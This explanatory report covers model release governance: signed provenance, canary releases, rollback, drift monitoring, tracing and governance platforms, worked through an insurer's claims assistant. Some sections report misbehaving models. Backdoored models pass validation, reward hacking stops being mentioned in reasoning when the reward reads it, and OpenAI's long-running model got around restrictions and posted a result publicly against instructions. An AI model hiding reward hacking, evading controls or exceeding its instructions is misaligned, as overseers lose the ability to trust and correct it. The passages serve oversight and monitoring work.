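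An attacker who controls the training computers can produce a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off, and the model will still come with valid attestations. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that with SLSA and in-toto, users have to trust whoever signed the statement about the file instead of trusting the file itself. They also cite work by Gu and colleagues showing that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation, so testing may not reveal the backdoor either.

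Their most practical suggestion is to check the stages of the process separately. Preparing the insurer's training letters and compressing the finished weights can both give the same output every time, so an auditor can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training then depends on a signed statement. An auditor could also repeat the training several times and check whether the original model falls within the normal range of results, or rely on special processors that sign a record of the software they run. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

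A signature also doesn't show how good a test is. The insurer could test its filter on ten easy sentences and sign the result as validly as one from 10,000 difficult sentences. A gate that requires "a signed privacy test" will accept either result unless its policy also specifies the test suite and the minimum number of trials.

The insurer cannot hash the weights of the hosted model, which does most of the assistant's work, and has only the provider's word that the model name in each response is correct. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a customer needs a local copy or a neutral registry whose history nobody can rewrite to enforce a fixed version, and customers of hosted models usually have neither. They propose contracts under which the provider commits cryptographically to the exact state of the model it serves. For example, the provider could sign a hash of the weights and serving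 software and return it with each answer. The insurer still could not see what ran on the provider's computers, but it would have a signed commitment to use as evidence in a dispute.

### When the reward function reads the model's reasoning

Every hash and signature can be valid even if something went wrong in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score also depends on the reasoning the model writes before it answers, training shapes that reasoning too. The model may then continue reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, but stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

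Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less.

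Google also examined a comparable run with "thought visibility" removed, and the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This supports the view that training pressure on the reasoning was why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run, though it is a single comparison.

The most useful setting to record is whether the reward function has access to the model's reasoning. If the training record has a field for this, a policy check can stop any run in which it does. A hash of the settings file can show that nobody has changed the setting, but not that the setting is right.

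The field can also be wrong, because a bug may pass the reasoning to the reward function even when the setting is "no". Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a similar technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, one of which was also affected by a separate, much smaller error.

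Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests looking at 100 random samples of the exact text that the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 samples look fine is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. For rare errors, Redwood Research proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a saved episode and rescores it. If the score changes by more than it does when an unchanged episode is rescored, the reward function is probably reading the reasoning.

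Redwood Research estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic speculation. The training record should include the sampled inputs, the results of the swap test and the version of the code that assembles the inputs. Evaluators need these records later to interpret safety tests that rely on reading a model's reasoning. If the model was trained with a penalty on that reasoning, the absence of suspicious remarks is much weaker evidence that it behaved well.

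## Monitoring and rollback: what happens after release

Signatures can confirm that customers get the version the insurer tested, but customers will still ask questions the tests didn't cover. Staff use monitoring to notice the resulting failures, usually without the known right answers that an evaluation has. Logging only stores what happened, so a log may hold a thousand failed payments that nobody has read. With monitoring, a program might count the failures and alert someone at the twentieth.

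### Ways to limit the damage from a bad release

In a shadow run, the software copies real requests to the new version and stores its answers without showing them to customers. The insurer has to connect the shadow version's payment tool to a test account, or some customers will get paid twice. Shadow runs work well for single replies but badly for long conversations, because the customer answers the live version's questions and the shadow version may have asked something else.

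A canary release gives the new version to a small share of customers first. The software should assign versions by customer, for example from a hash of the customer number, so that nobody changes version halfway through a claim.

A feature flag is a setting that turns a feature on or off for chosen users while the software is running, without a new build. If the insurer puts the payment tool behind a flag, staff can switch payments off while the assistant keeps answering questions. The logs should record whether the flag is on or off, because the assistant without payments is a different system from the one the insurer tested.

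Rollback returns users to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had caused GPT-4o to flatter its users.

### From a 1% canary to a rollback

Suppose version 21 of the claims assistant is live in October 2026, and the provider will retire the hosted model behind it on 30 November. Version 22 uses the successor model and has passed every gate. On 5 October, the pipeline releases it to 1% of customers.

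The insurer handles about 460 claims a week, so a 1% canary receives about five. Claims handlers check them all and find no errors, but this is weak evidence. A version that got one claim in five wrong would still have a 33% chance of getting all five right. A 1% canary suits a company with millions of requests a day, but at the insurer it catches only gross faults, such as a payment tool that never responds.

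On 12 October, the pipeline raises the share to 10%. Under a trigger that the head of home claims approved in advance, everyone returns to version 21 if handlers find nine wrong payments among the first 50 claims, or a single payment to the wrong person. Version 21 pays the wrong amount in about 8% of claims. If version 22 had the same error rate, the chance of reaching nine errors would be only 1.7%. If its error rate were 25%, the chance would be 91%. A rise from 8% to 12% would set off the trigger only about one time in seven, so the insurer needs larger samples later to detect smaller increases.

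On 19 October, a handler finds the ninth wrong payment in the 43rd of version 22's claims to be checked. Handlers have also checked 43 of version 21's claims from the same days and found three errors, so an unusually hard week does not explain the difference. The pipeline cuts version 22's share to zero and passes its unfinished conversations to claims handlers.

Eight of the nine customers had corrected the amount of their claim during the conversation, for instance from 300 to 400 euros after finding another receipt, but version 22 had paid the first figure. The invented customers in the test suite never correct themselves. The insurer pays the shortfalls, adds tasks in which customers do, and sends a repaired version 23 back to the quick tests.

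The rollback restores everything in version 21's registry entry. If an engineer had restored only the old model and kept version 22's prompt, customers would have received a combination that nobody had tested.

### What to measure

Tool errors are the easiest signal to monitor. If the payment tool starts rejecting dates, a program can count the rejections within minutes. Policy violations are also easy to count when ordinary code can recognise them. Although the payment tool blocks any request above 500 euros, a sudden increase in such requests suggests that something has changed.

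Complaints reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they arrive late and are skewed towards errors that hurt customers. Customers who are overpaid, for example, mostly don't complain.

Handlers or a judge model can estimate quality directly by grading a random sample of conversations. If the error rate is 8%, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way with 50 conversations a week, and about 3.8 with 200. The insurer may want to check more of its expensive claims, but it should report those results separately so that the average still describes ordinary customers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, describes how much traffic to sample as an open problem.

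Input drift is a change in what customers send. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts inputs into categories and compares each category's expected share *e*, taken from an earlier period, with its actual share *a*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

The index is zero if no share has changed, and many companies set an alert at 0.2. After a storm, the insurer's calculation might look like this:

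| Type of claim | Expected share | Share this week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| Storm | 20% | 50% | 0.275 |
| Theft | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Other | 15% | 10% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.417 |

The result is twice the usual threshold, and most of it comes from storm claims. This gives handlers a reason to grade more storm claims that week, but it does not show that the assistant is getting claims wrong.

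PSI is unreliable on small samples. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset with 14 features, drawing every day's records from the same data so that any alarm was false. With ten bins per feature and a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 29 days at 100, and on an average of 1.6 days at 200. The insurer has fewer than 70 claims a day, so if it tracks many features it should calculate PSI weekly.

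The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better in the same simulation. It averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size and detected drift on up to 90% of the days that had it. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, also raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the real drift. Singh concludes that a stricter threshold, corrected for the number of tests, greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results do not support this, because the counts for samples of up to 200 are identical with and without the correction.

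### Tracing a bad answer to a version

A trace records everything that happened in response to one request. It consists of spans. Each span covers one step, such as a call to the model or a tool, and includes the step's start time, end time and labels. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting these records from different programs.

In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry. Most of them work for the company that develops it. An application registers its agent and risk tier once, at startup, and every later span includes both. Spans for model calls also include the model ID, duration and token count, and the platform adds hashes of the input and output. Staff register each deployment and version, so their reviews and incident reports refer to a specific one.

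If the insurer added its own version label, the trace of a wrong payment might contain these spans:

| Span | Labels |
|---|---|
| Conversation | claims-assistant, version 22, with its hash; canary group; payments flag on; risk tier high |
| Policy search | Index built 1 October; identifiers of the four passages found |
| Claim lookup | Tool version 4.2; loss before the excess |
| Model call | Model ID returned by the provider; 2,140 tokens; 3.1 seconds |
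| Payment | Tool version 2.0; 200 euros; accepted |

Each service passes the trace's identifier to the next along with the request, so staff can link the payment team's records to the assistant's and count wrong payments by version, index or tool.

Many teams record version numbers but never link them to changes in the data. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations. One participant said the team tracked versions but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with changes in the data. The same group described spending two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in how the system took in source data.

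Traces also copy customers' personal data into another system. Traccia can mask this data by searching for patterns before the trace leaves the application, but this works better for email addresses than for a customer's account of an illness. The platform deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the billing plan but keeps reviews in a separate database, so an approval can outlast the trace it refers to. Naik and colleagues use the example of a loan assistant to show how the records fit together, but the example doesn't show how many faults the records help staff find.

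### When there are too many alerts

Alert fatigue sets in when staff receive so many alerts that need no action that they stop taking them seriously. In two of the seven focus groups, practitioners told Leest and colleagues that extensive monitoring produced many false positives. In five groups, practitioners could easily see that data had shifted but struggled to tell a technical failure from a harmless change such as a sales campaign.

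Nirujan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by the same four researchers for the stronger claim that repeated useless alerts can lead teams to ignore their monitors or switch them off. The 2025 paper describes the false positives but no team that ignored or switched off its monitors. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, found that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue, and that they had trouble setting thresholds. According to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), engineers often choose thresholds by individual judgement, for example by setting an alert for whenever the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. Alert fatigue is a credible problem, but the evidence for it is largely what practitioners say about their own work. The focus-group study did not check participants'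 accounts against alert settings or incident records.

One team in the focus groups reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals moved together. The insurer could similarly record a high PSI without alerting anyone, and call the assistant's owner only if handlers' corrections also rise. But some serious faults, such as a payment to the wrong person, affect a single signal and should raise an alert by themselves.

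Filtering software can help with very large volumes of alerts. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a gaming platform where such software cut daily alerts by 95%, from 300,000 to about 15,000. That still left about ten a minute, so another component summarised them and identified which needed an engineer, with 98% accuracy. The software also proposed more than 300 changes to the alert rules, and engineers adopted nearly 100. These alerts came from ordinary cloud systems, and filtering them does not help detect errors that trigger no alert, such as an AI assistant paying the wrong amount.

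### When nobody knows the right answer

Ground truth is the correct answer used to judge a system's output. Once a system is in use, ground truth often arrives late, and sometimes the system's own action keeps anyone from learning it. If the assistant wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the insurer may never find out.

Some teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed do not act on the model's predictions for a small group of cases, so that they can see what happens without intervention. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or the cost of leaving a risky case alone. The insurer can more easily send a random 2% of claims, about 40 a month, to handlers who decide them without seeing the assistant's answer.

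Hospitals face a harder version of this problem with software that looks for disease in scans. Having specialists re-examine every scan would cost too much. The American College of Radiology (2024) therefore launched Assess-AI, a registry that monitors such software across many hospitals. It relies on radiologists' written reports, which hospitals already produce.

For each scan, the hospital sends the registry the AI system's result and a de-identified copy of the report. According to the American College of Radiology, commercial language models extract the findings from the report, and the registry checks whether these agree with the AI result. Hospitals can track the agreement rate over time, compare it with national figures for the same use, and investigate mismatches locally. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists twelve uses, including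 detecting bleeding in the skull and blood clots in the lungs. It also describes new professional guidance under which hospitals should monitor for drift and define stop rules, which serve the same purpose as the insurer's rollback trigger.

The radiologist's report is only a substitute for ground truth. The radiologist may have missed the same bleed as the AI, or may have seen the AI result before writing the report. The language model may also misread the report, so Nirujan and colleagues point out that the method for producing labels needs checking too.

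The overall agreement rate can also mislead when a condition is rare. Suppose reports describe bleeding in 55 of 1,000 scans. An AI system that finds 50 of these and raises 10 false alarms agrees with the reports 98.5% of the time. A broken system that never flags anything still agrees 94.5% of the time. Hospitals need separate figures for missed cases and false alarms.

Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* describes the registry when it was still small, with four health systems fully connected and dozens preparing to join. The College's announcements explain how the registry works but don't include a count of the faults it has found.

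### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In August and September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers although the weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

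On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server caused some models to insert out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Around the same time, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each word, which exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had removed a workaround that had masked the bug since December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

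Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally tested changes on small canary groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different servers, so users' reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

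An average score was a poor way to detect the misrouting. Even if every misrouted answer in early August had been wrong, the score on a test spread over all of Sonnet 4's traffic would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. Comparing scores by server type could have shown a much larger gap, but only if each trace recorded which server had produced the answer.

Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September and fixed the routing on 4 September, though that fix took until 16 September to reach most platforms. It withdrew the word-selection code one model at a time, starting on 4 September. For Sonnet 4 it did so as a precaution, without having reproduced the bug. It closed the incident on 17 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

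The company then developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. These measures did not prevent the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, when changes outside the model's weights again got past internal tests.

An insurer using an affected model would have seen no change in its registry. Its canary comparison would not have revealed the problem either, since a fault at the provider lowers the scores of both versions. To detect it, the insurer would have needed to compare current results with those from July.

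### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work by itself for very long periods. The company gave a limited number of staff access, monitored how the model behaved, and soon saw failures that its existing pre-release tests had not caught. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around the restriction.

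The tests were designed for shorter tasks, and many existing controls checked one action at a time. The model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its users would not have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the work and alert the user, and gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

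Staff tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the company gives no catch rate, the model did not always attempt the same action again, and a replay of known failures cannot show how the monitor handles new ones.

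OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

The limited release served its purpose as a canary by exposing the failures while few people were using the model, but it did not contain every effect. In one case, the model posted a result on a public website, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it.

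### When rollback fails

Rollback changes what a system does next but cannot take back a payment it has sent or a post it has published, so actions that nobody can undo need a limit or an approval beforehand.

Rollback also requires an earlier version that still runs. If the insurer had found version 22's fault in December, it could not have returned to version 21, because the provider would already have retired the model behind it. The insurer could prepare by testing a fallback version on another provider's model, or by keeping enough handlers available to take over payments. Even a version that still runs may be unsafe to restore, for example if the insurer replaced it because of a security flaw.

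Users may also come to depend on the new behaviour, so a rollback is likely to disrupt more the longer a version has been live. Suppose a later version of the assistant accepts photographs of damage, and after three months repair firms have built their own software around this. Returning to the previous version would stop their claims. The insurer would do better to switch off only the faulty part with a feature flag, or to repair the new version while handlers check its output.

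Rollback is weakest for published weights. A developer can delete the files from a public hub or replace them with a corrected model, but everyone who downloaded the originals can keep them and make fine-tuned copies. The developer can run a canary release only before publishing the weights, by offering the model as a hosted service that it can switch off.

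## How platforms connect the parts, and the evidence that they help

An alert can start a rollback only if the monitor and the pipeline have the same version marked as live. Registries, evaluation trackers, pipelines and monitors are often separate programs that number their records differently. One release might be version 14 in the registry, run 8812 in the tracker and deployment 305 in the pipeline. A platform connects these records, either by keeping them in one database or by passing identifiers from tool to tool.

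### What passes between the tools

Separate tools usually exchange events, which are short messages that one program sends to another when something changes. A common method is the webhook, in which the sender posts the message to a web address that the receiving program watches. A release process needs at least these events:

| Event | From and to | Identifiers it must carry | What breaks without them |
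|---|---|---|---|
| New candidate | Pipeline to registry | Code commit, content hash | Nobody can tell which change produced the version |
| Tests finished | Evaluation tracker to release gate | Content hash, run number, suite version | The gate may accept another version's score |
| Version approved | Release gate to registry | Content hash, run numbers, policy revision, approver | Nobody can tell what evidence the approver had |
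| Version released | Pipeline to registry and monitor | Content hash, deployment number, share of users | The monitor mixes errors from old and new versions |
| Alert | Monitor to owner and pipeline | Deployment number, trace identifiers | Staff do not know which version to withdraw |
| Rollback | Pipeline to registry and monitor | Deployment number, hashes of both versions | The registry still lists the withdrawn version as live |
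| New test after a failure | Incident record to evaluation tracker | Trace identifier, new suite version | A repaired version may pass without facing the same failure |
| Hosted model retiring | Provider to registry | Exact model ID, shutdown date | The owner finds out when requests fail |

The content hash is the safest identifier to pass on, because an alias can later point to a different version and a version number is meaningful only in the registry that issued it. Each tool should add its own record number so that staff can find the full record later.

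Retirement notices often arrive by email, which pipelines don't read. OpenAI also lets software look up a model's shutdown date in its list of models, so a registry can check the list daily and create the event itself. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models.

Event messages can get lost, arrive twice or arrive in the wrong order. If a registry acts on the latest message, and the message that a version went live arrives after the one that it was withdrawn, the registry will list the withdrawn version as live. Numbering the messages solves the ordering problem. To catch lost messages, a program can check every night that the hash of the running system matches the one in the registry.

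### From a complaint back to an approval

Suppose a customer complains to the insurer in November 2026. On 15 October, the claims assistant settled the customer's claim based on a loss of 300 euros, although the customer had corrected the figure to 400 during the conversation. A claims handler wants to know who approved that version of the assistant, and on what evidence.

The complaint contains only a claim number. The payment record for that claim holds a trace identifier, and the trace holds the content hash of the version that answered, b71d…03ea. The registry lists this hash as version 22. The approval filed under it names the head of home claims and gives the date, the release policy revision and the test run numbers. The evaluation tracker records the same hash on those runs. Version 22 passed them, but none of the simulated customers corrected a figure, so the tests could not have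 produced a warning for the head of home claims to ignore.

If the trace had recorded only the alias "production", the search would have failed. On 15 October, one customer in ten was using version 22 and the rest version 21, so the alias and date would not have identified the version. The search would also have failed if the insurer had already deleted the trace. Copying the hash into the payment record avoids this second problem, because the insurer keeps payment records for much longer.

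The handler had to follow five links: claim to trace, trace to hash, hash to registry entry, registry entry to approval, and approval to test runs. If each link is intact in 95% of cases, independently of the others, staff can trace only about 77% of complaints back to the test runs (0.95^5).

### A suite from one vendor

Microsoft's 2026 governance architecture connects the company's own products. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement*, it covers nine areas, including data, models, evaluations, identity, audit and agents. Developers build and evaluate applications in Microsoft Foundry. Entra ID manages identities, Purview handles data governance and compliance, and Defender handles security.

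A gateway in Foundry checks who is making each request and enforces quotas and policies. It can also control and log calls to tool servers, without changes to the servers or the agents that use them. Checkpoints can stop an agent before it calls a model or runs a tool, and require human approval for higher-impact actions. These controls add to a release gate because they can block a single action by a version that passed every test. But an application that calls a model directly, without going through the gateway, avoids both the controls and the log.

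According to IBM, version 2.3.1 of its watsonx.governance suite combines Watson OpenScale, which evaluates and monitors models; AI Factsheets, which records facts about them; and the model-risk functions of OpenPages, a program for managing business risk. Staff create a "use case" for a business problem and attach models to it. IBM says they can include models from other companies' platforms once an administrator has turned on tracking for those models.

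AI Factsheets tracks only the models that somebody adds to a use case. IBM presents this as a way to leave out samples and other unimportant models, but it also means that an auditor who looks only at the inventory won't find a model that a team forgot to add.

### Separate tools joined by scripts

Other teams keep separate tools and write their own code to connect them. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that classifies the sentiment of YouTube comments. The project tests and registers its models in MLflow. A step in its automated GitHub workflow then runs a script that moves the chosen version to MLflow's "Production" stage.

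Another project in the study, a fake news detector, connects three tools. Prefect, a program that runs pipelines, starts a job that loads the data and the model through MLflow and makes predictions. Evidently AI then checks for drift or worse performance, and the job uses the result to trigger retraining.

A team can add an evaluation tool in the same way. Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing AI applications, reads its prompts, test cases and scoring rules from a file (OpenAI, 2026). The team can keep this file with its code, so changes to the tests go through the same review as changes to the code.

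The team can replace one tool without giving up the others, but it has to maintain the scripts. MLflow, for example, has deprecated its stages in favour of aliases, so a team will probably have to rewrite any script that moves versions to the "Production" stage. The tools also lacked some connections. Zampetti and colleagues quote a request for MLflow to start a GitHub workflow when someone changes a version's tag to "Production", which MLflow's maintainers have since closed as fixed.

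### A governance layer on top

A governance layer collects evidence from existing tools without replacing them. Credo AI sells one, and says the platform copies model versions and their metadata from managed MLflow, the edition that Databricks hosts, into its own registry.

Credo AI's connecting software uses three main identifiers: the name of the use case, a key for the "policy pack" (the set of controls the use case must satisfy), and a link to the assessment plan. The documentation's entry for the policy pack key still contains an unanswered question, "where do we get this?", apparently from its writer. Credo AI defines evidence as any evaluation of an AI system in the format that the platform accepts. The identifiers connect a test to a business use and a set of rules, but the evidence also needs the hash of the system version. Without it, an approved use case could cover a version that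 nobody tested.

Information can also flow in the other direction. *How Azure AI Foundry and Partners Simplify Governance Without Slowing Developers Down* (Sameki, 2025) describes how Microsoft links Foundry to Credo AI, to a similar product called Saidot, and to its own Purview Compliance Manager. Compliance staff use one of these products to decide what to test. Foundry supplies sample code and matches each requirement to an evaluator, a program that scores one quality such as safety. Developers run the tests and see the results in Foundry. The compliance staff also receive the results, and can approve the release or ask for changes.

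A governance layer suits a company whose teams already use different tools. However, its copy of the evidence is only as recent as the last transfer. The layer can report a missing test, but it can block a release only if the pipeline queries it first.

### Documented functions and sales claims

Vendors' descriptions of the same product often differ on how much work is left to the customer. *Making AI Apps Enterprise-Ready with Microsoft Purview and Microsoft Foundry* (Dhanapathi, 2026) opens with "One toggle. Full compliance. No custom code." Sameki, also writing for Microsoft, tells customers that they still have to assign responsibility and sort their applications by risk. A setting can make Foundry send data to Purview, but the customer has to make those decisions.

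On its MLflow page, Credo AI promises governance without additional work from the teams that develop models. The page also instructs customers to register their models in managed MLflow, which is extra work for any team that does not already do so. Credo AI says in its company history that automated evidence replaced "months of manual documentation". A buyer could test this by timing the paperwork for a few releases before and after installing the product. The buyer should separately measure how many faulty versions reach customers, because automated evidence may save a great deal of time without changing that number.

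### How open-source projects use these tools

Zampetti and colleagues provide the best count of how teams use such tools. They chose eight open-source frameworks and collected GitHub's lists of the projects that depend on them, which had 53,925 entries. After they removed tutorials, projects with fewer than ten stars and projects not written in Python, 1,557 entries remained. They then searched the code and found 969 projects that actually used at least one framework. (Nirujan and colleagues' review gives the size of this study as 53,925 repositories, which is the figure before any filtering.)

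| Framework | Main purpose | Projects using it | Projects running it in a GitHub workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | Tracking experiments | 447 | 2 |
| MLflow | Tracking experiments, registering models | 400 | 8 |
| Prefect | Running pipelines | 79 | 10 |
| Evidently AI | Checking data and models, including in use | 23 | 1 |
| BentoML | Putting models into service | 22 | 1 |
| Metaflow | Running pipelines | 18 | 0 |
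| Kedro | Defining pipelines | 15 | 2 |
| Deepchecks | Checking data and models | 5 | 0 |

Only 24 of the 969 projects, about 2.5%, ran a framework in a GitHub workflow, and 29 combined two or more frameworks, most often MLflow with Prefect. Of the 400 projects with MLflow, 189 used it for training, 9 for validating models and 5 for deploying them. The study counts 406 projects that used Weights & Biases for monitoring, but they mostly monitored experiments rather than models in use.

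Developers added the tools that needed a few lines of code and mostly left out those that required reorganising a project. Zampetti and colleagues suggest that the effort of adapting code may explain why few projects use pipeline frameworks. They also suggest that the low use of tools such as Evidently AI may be a sign that open-source projects are immature. Another explanation is that many of these projects have no users to monitor, because they publish code rather than run a service.

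Zampetti and colleagues studied only public projects, so a bank's private pipeline would not appear in their data. They looked for automation only in GitHub workflows. They also left out frameworks that deal only with narrow aspects of language models, such as testing them, so the figures are weak evidence about companies that build on hosted models. The study measures how many projects use the tools, but not whether those projects release fewer faulty versions.

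### What researchers have built and tested

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies to find out how organisations put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in working systems. They began with 2,590 records, and two reviewers checked 455 studies in full. The reviewers' agreement on which studies to include was low, with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set.

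The review concludes that existing tools detect, document or govern separate parts of a system's life but rarely connect them in a closed loop. In such a loop, a problem in use prompts staff to review the system and then change it or its tests, and the records show each step. Nirujan and colleagues found that data platforms, model servers and governance systems often monitor different parts of a pipeline separately, which makes it harder for staff to find the cause of an alert.

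Some of the studies show that individual connections are technically feasible. Reda and colleagues built a phishing detector that sends copies of its data to a separate monitoring service. The system handled 2,300 requests a second with a delay of about 50 milliseconds and detected drift within 18 seconds, so monitoring did not have to slow the detector down. AIPassport, a system for medical AI, stores datasets, processing steps, models and human approvals as linked records. An auditor can search these records for the approval behind a model, much as the insurer's claims handler did by following the hash.

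Other designs for railways and aviation use monitoring results to trigger a new safety assessment when conditions change. Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry, is the clearest closed loop in the review because what hospital staff learn from examining a mismatch goes back into monitoring.

These studies show that engineers can build the connections. To show that the connections help, researchers would have to follow similar teams with and without them and compare how many faults reached users and how long staff took to trace each fault. None of the studies described here made that comparison. Nirujan and colleagues call for long-term studies of cost, reliability and adoption.

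An organisation can run its own small test by picking 20 complaints at random and trying to trace each back to an approval. If it fails on five, it needs to repair its identifiers before it buys another product. Even if it traces all 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

### Faulty methods inside governance tools

Well-connected tools can still give misleading results if the test method is poor. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), written for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, reviewed tools that governments and international organisations had published for assessing AI, including questionnaires, guidance and software. Most aimed to make systems fairer or easier to explain. Kaye and Dixon warned that tools without quality checks of their own could create a false sense of confidence.

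VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gave their main finding as 38% of 18 tools containing "faulty fixes". Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard setting* quotes more careful wording, that more than 38% of the tools "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic. That would be seven of the 18. The figure does not show how many tools gave wrong results, because a guide that only mentions a measure counts the same as a program that uses it.

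The finding is three years old and concerns public toolkits, not commercial release platforms. It still matters to a company that buys a platform with built-in evaluators, because a well-designed dashboard can make a score look more reliable than the method behind it.

Kaye's *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (2025) followed cases in Canada, Chile and Singapore, and concluded that tools need assessment before publication but that some faults may appear only in use. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop contribution based on 35 interviews and a survey of more than 400 tools, found that tools for auditing AI concentrate on evaluation. They give much less help with discovering harms that nobody has thought to test for, or with communicating the results, and a platform that connects only evaluation tools will have the same gap.

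### When the vendor closes the tool

Neptune ran a hosted experiment tracker, which stored the settings, results and files of its customers' training runs. OpenAI agreed to buy the company, saying it wanted to improve its own research tools, and Neptune gave users of the hosted service three months to leave. Neptune says it added instructions for model registries to its export program on 11 February 2026, but only for Neptune 2.x. The service closed on 6 March.

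Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* states that the company then permanently deleted all stored data, including runs, models, metrics, logs and uploaded files. If a customer's registry linked to a test record in Neptune that nobody had exported, that record is now lost and the link is broken. A hash of the lost file does not help, because it can only verify a copy that still exists.

OpenAI gave customers of its evaluation product, Evals, longer to leave. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the announcement to 3 June 2026, with existing evaluations becoming read-only on 31 October and the service closing on 30 November. Its store of reusable prompts had the same closing date, so a company that kept both its prompts and its tests with OpenAI had to move them at the same time.

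OpenAI recommended Promptfoo as the replacement, and its guide describes how to recreate each evaluation by hand. Results in Promptfoo are separate from the old runs, and scores based on text similarity may differ. OpenAI advises customers to validate any rebuilt grader, especially a judge model, before relying on it to detect regressions. A customer therefore needs to score its current version in both tools before the old one closes, as it would when changing judges.

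Lock-in can also happen when a vendor combines its products. In *AI Factsheets*, IBM says customers who use that product by itself must move to watsonx.governance, because an upcoming release will remove support for separate installations.

### When a model developer owns the test

OpenAI's recommendation of Promptfoo also involves a conflict of interest. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company. It said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. Customers use Promptfoo to look for weaknesses in models and to compare models from competing developers, and OpenAI benefits if its own models do well in those comparisons.

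The owner of a test tool could favour its own models without falsifying a score. It could choose a default judge that gives their style higher scores, add attacks that mainly affect competitors, or take longer to fix a bug that makes its products look better. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. VentureBeat noted in 2023 that Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the tools in Kaye and Dixon's review, while also building many of the systems that such tools measure. Kaye and Dixon recommended procedures to identify and prevent conflicts of interest.

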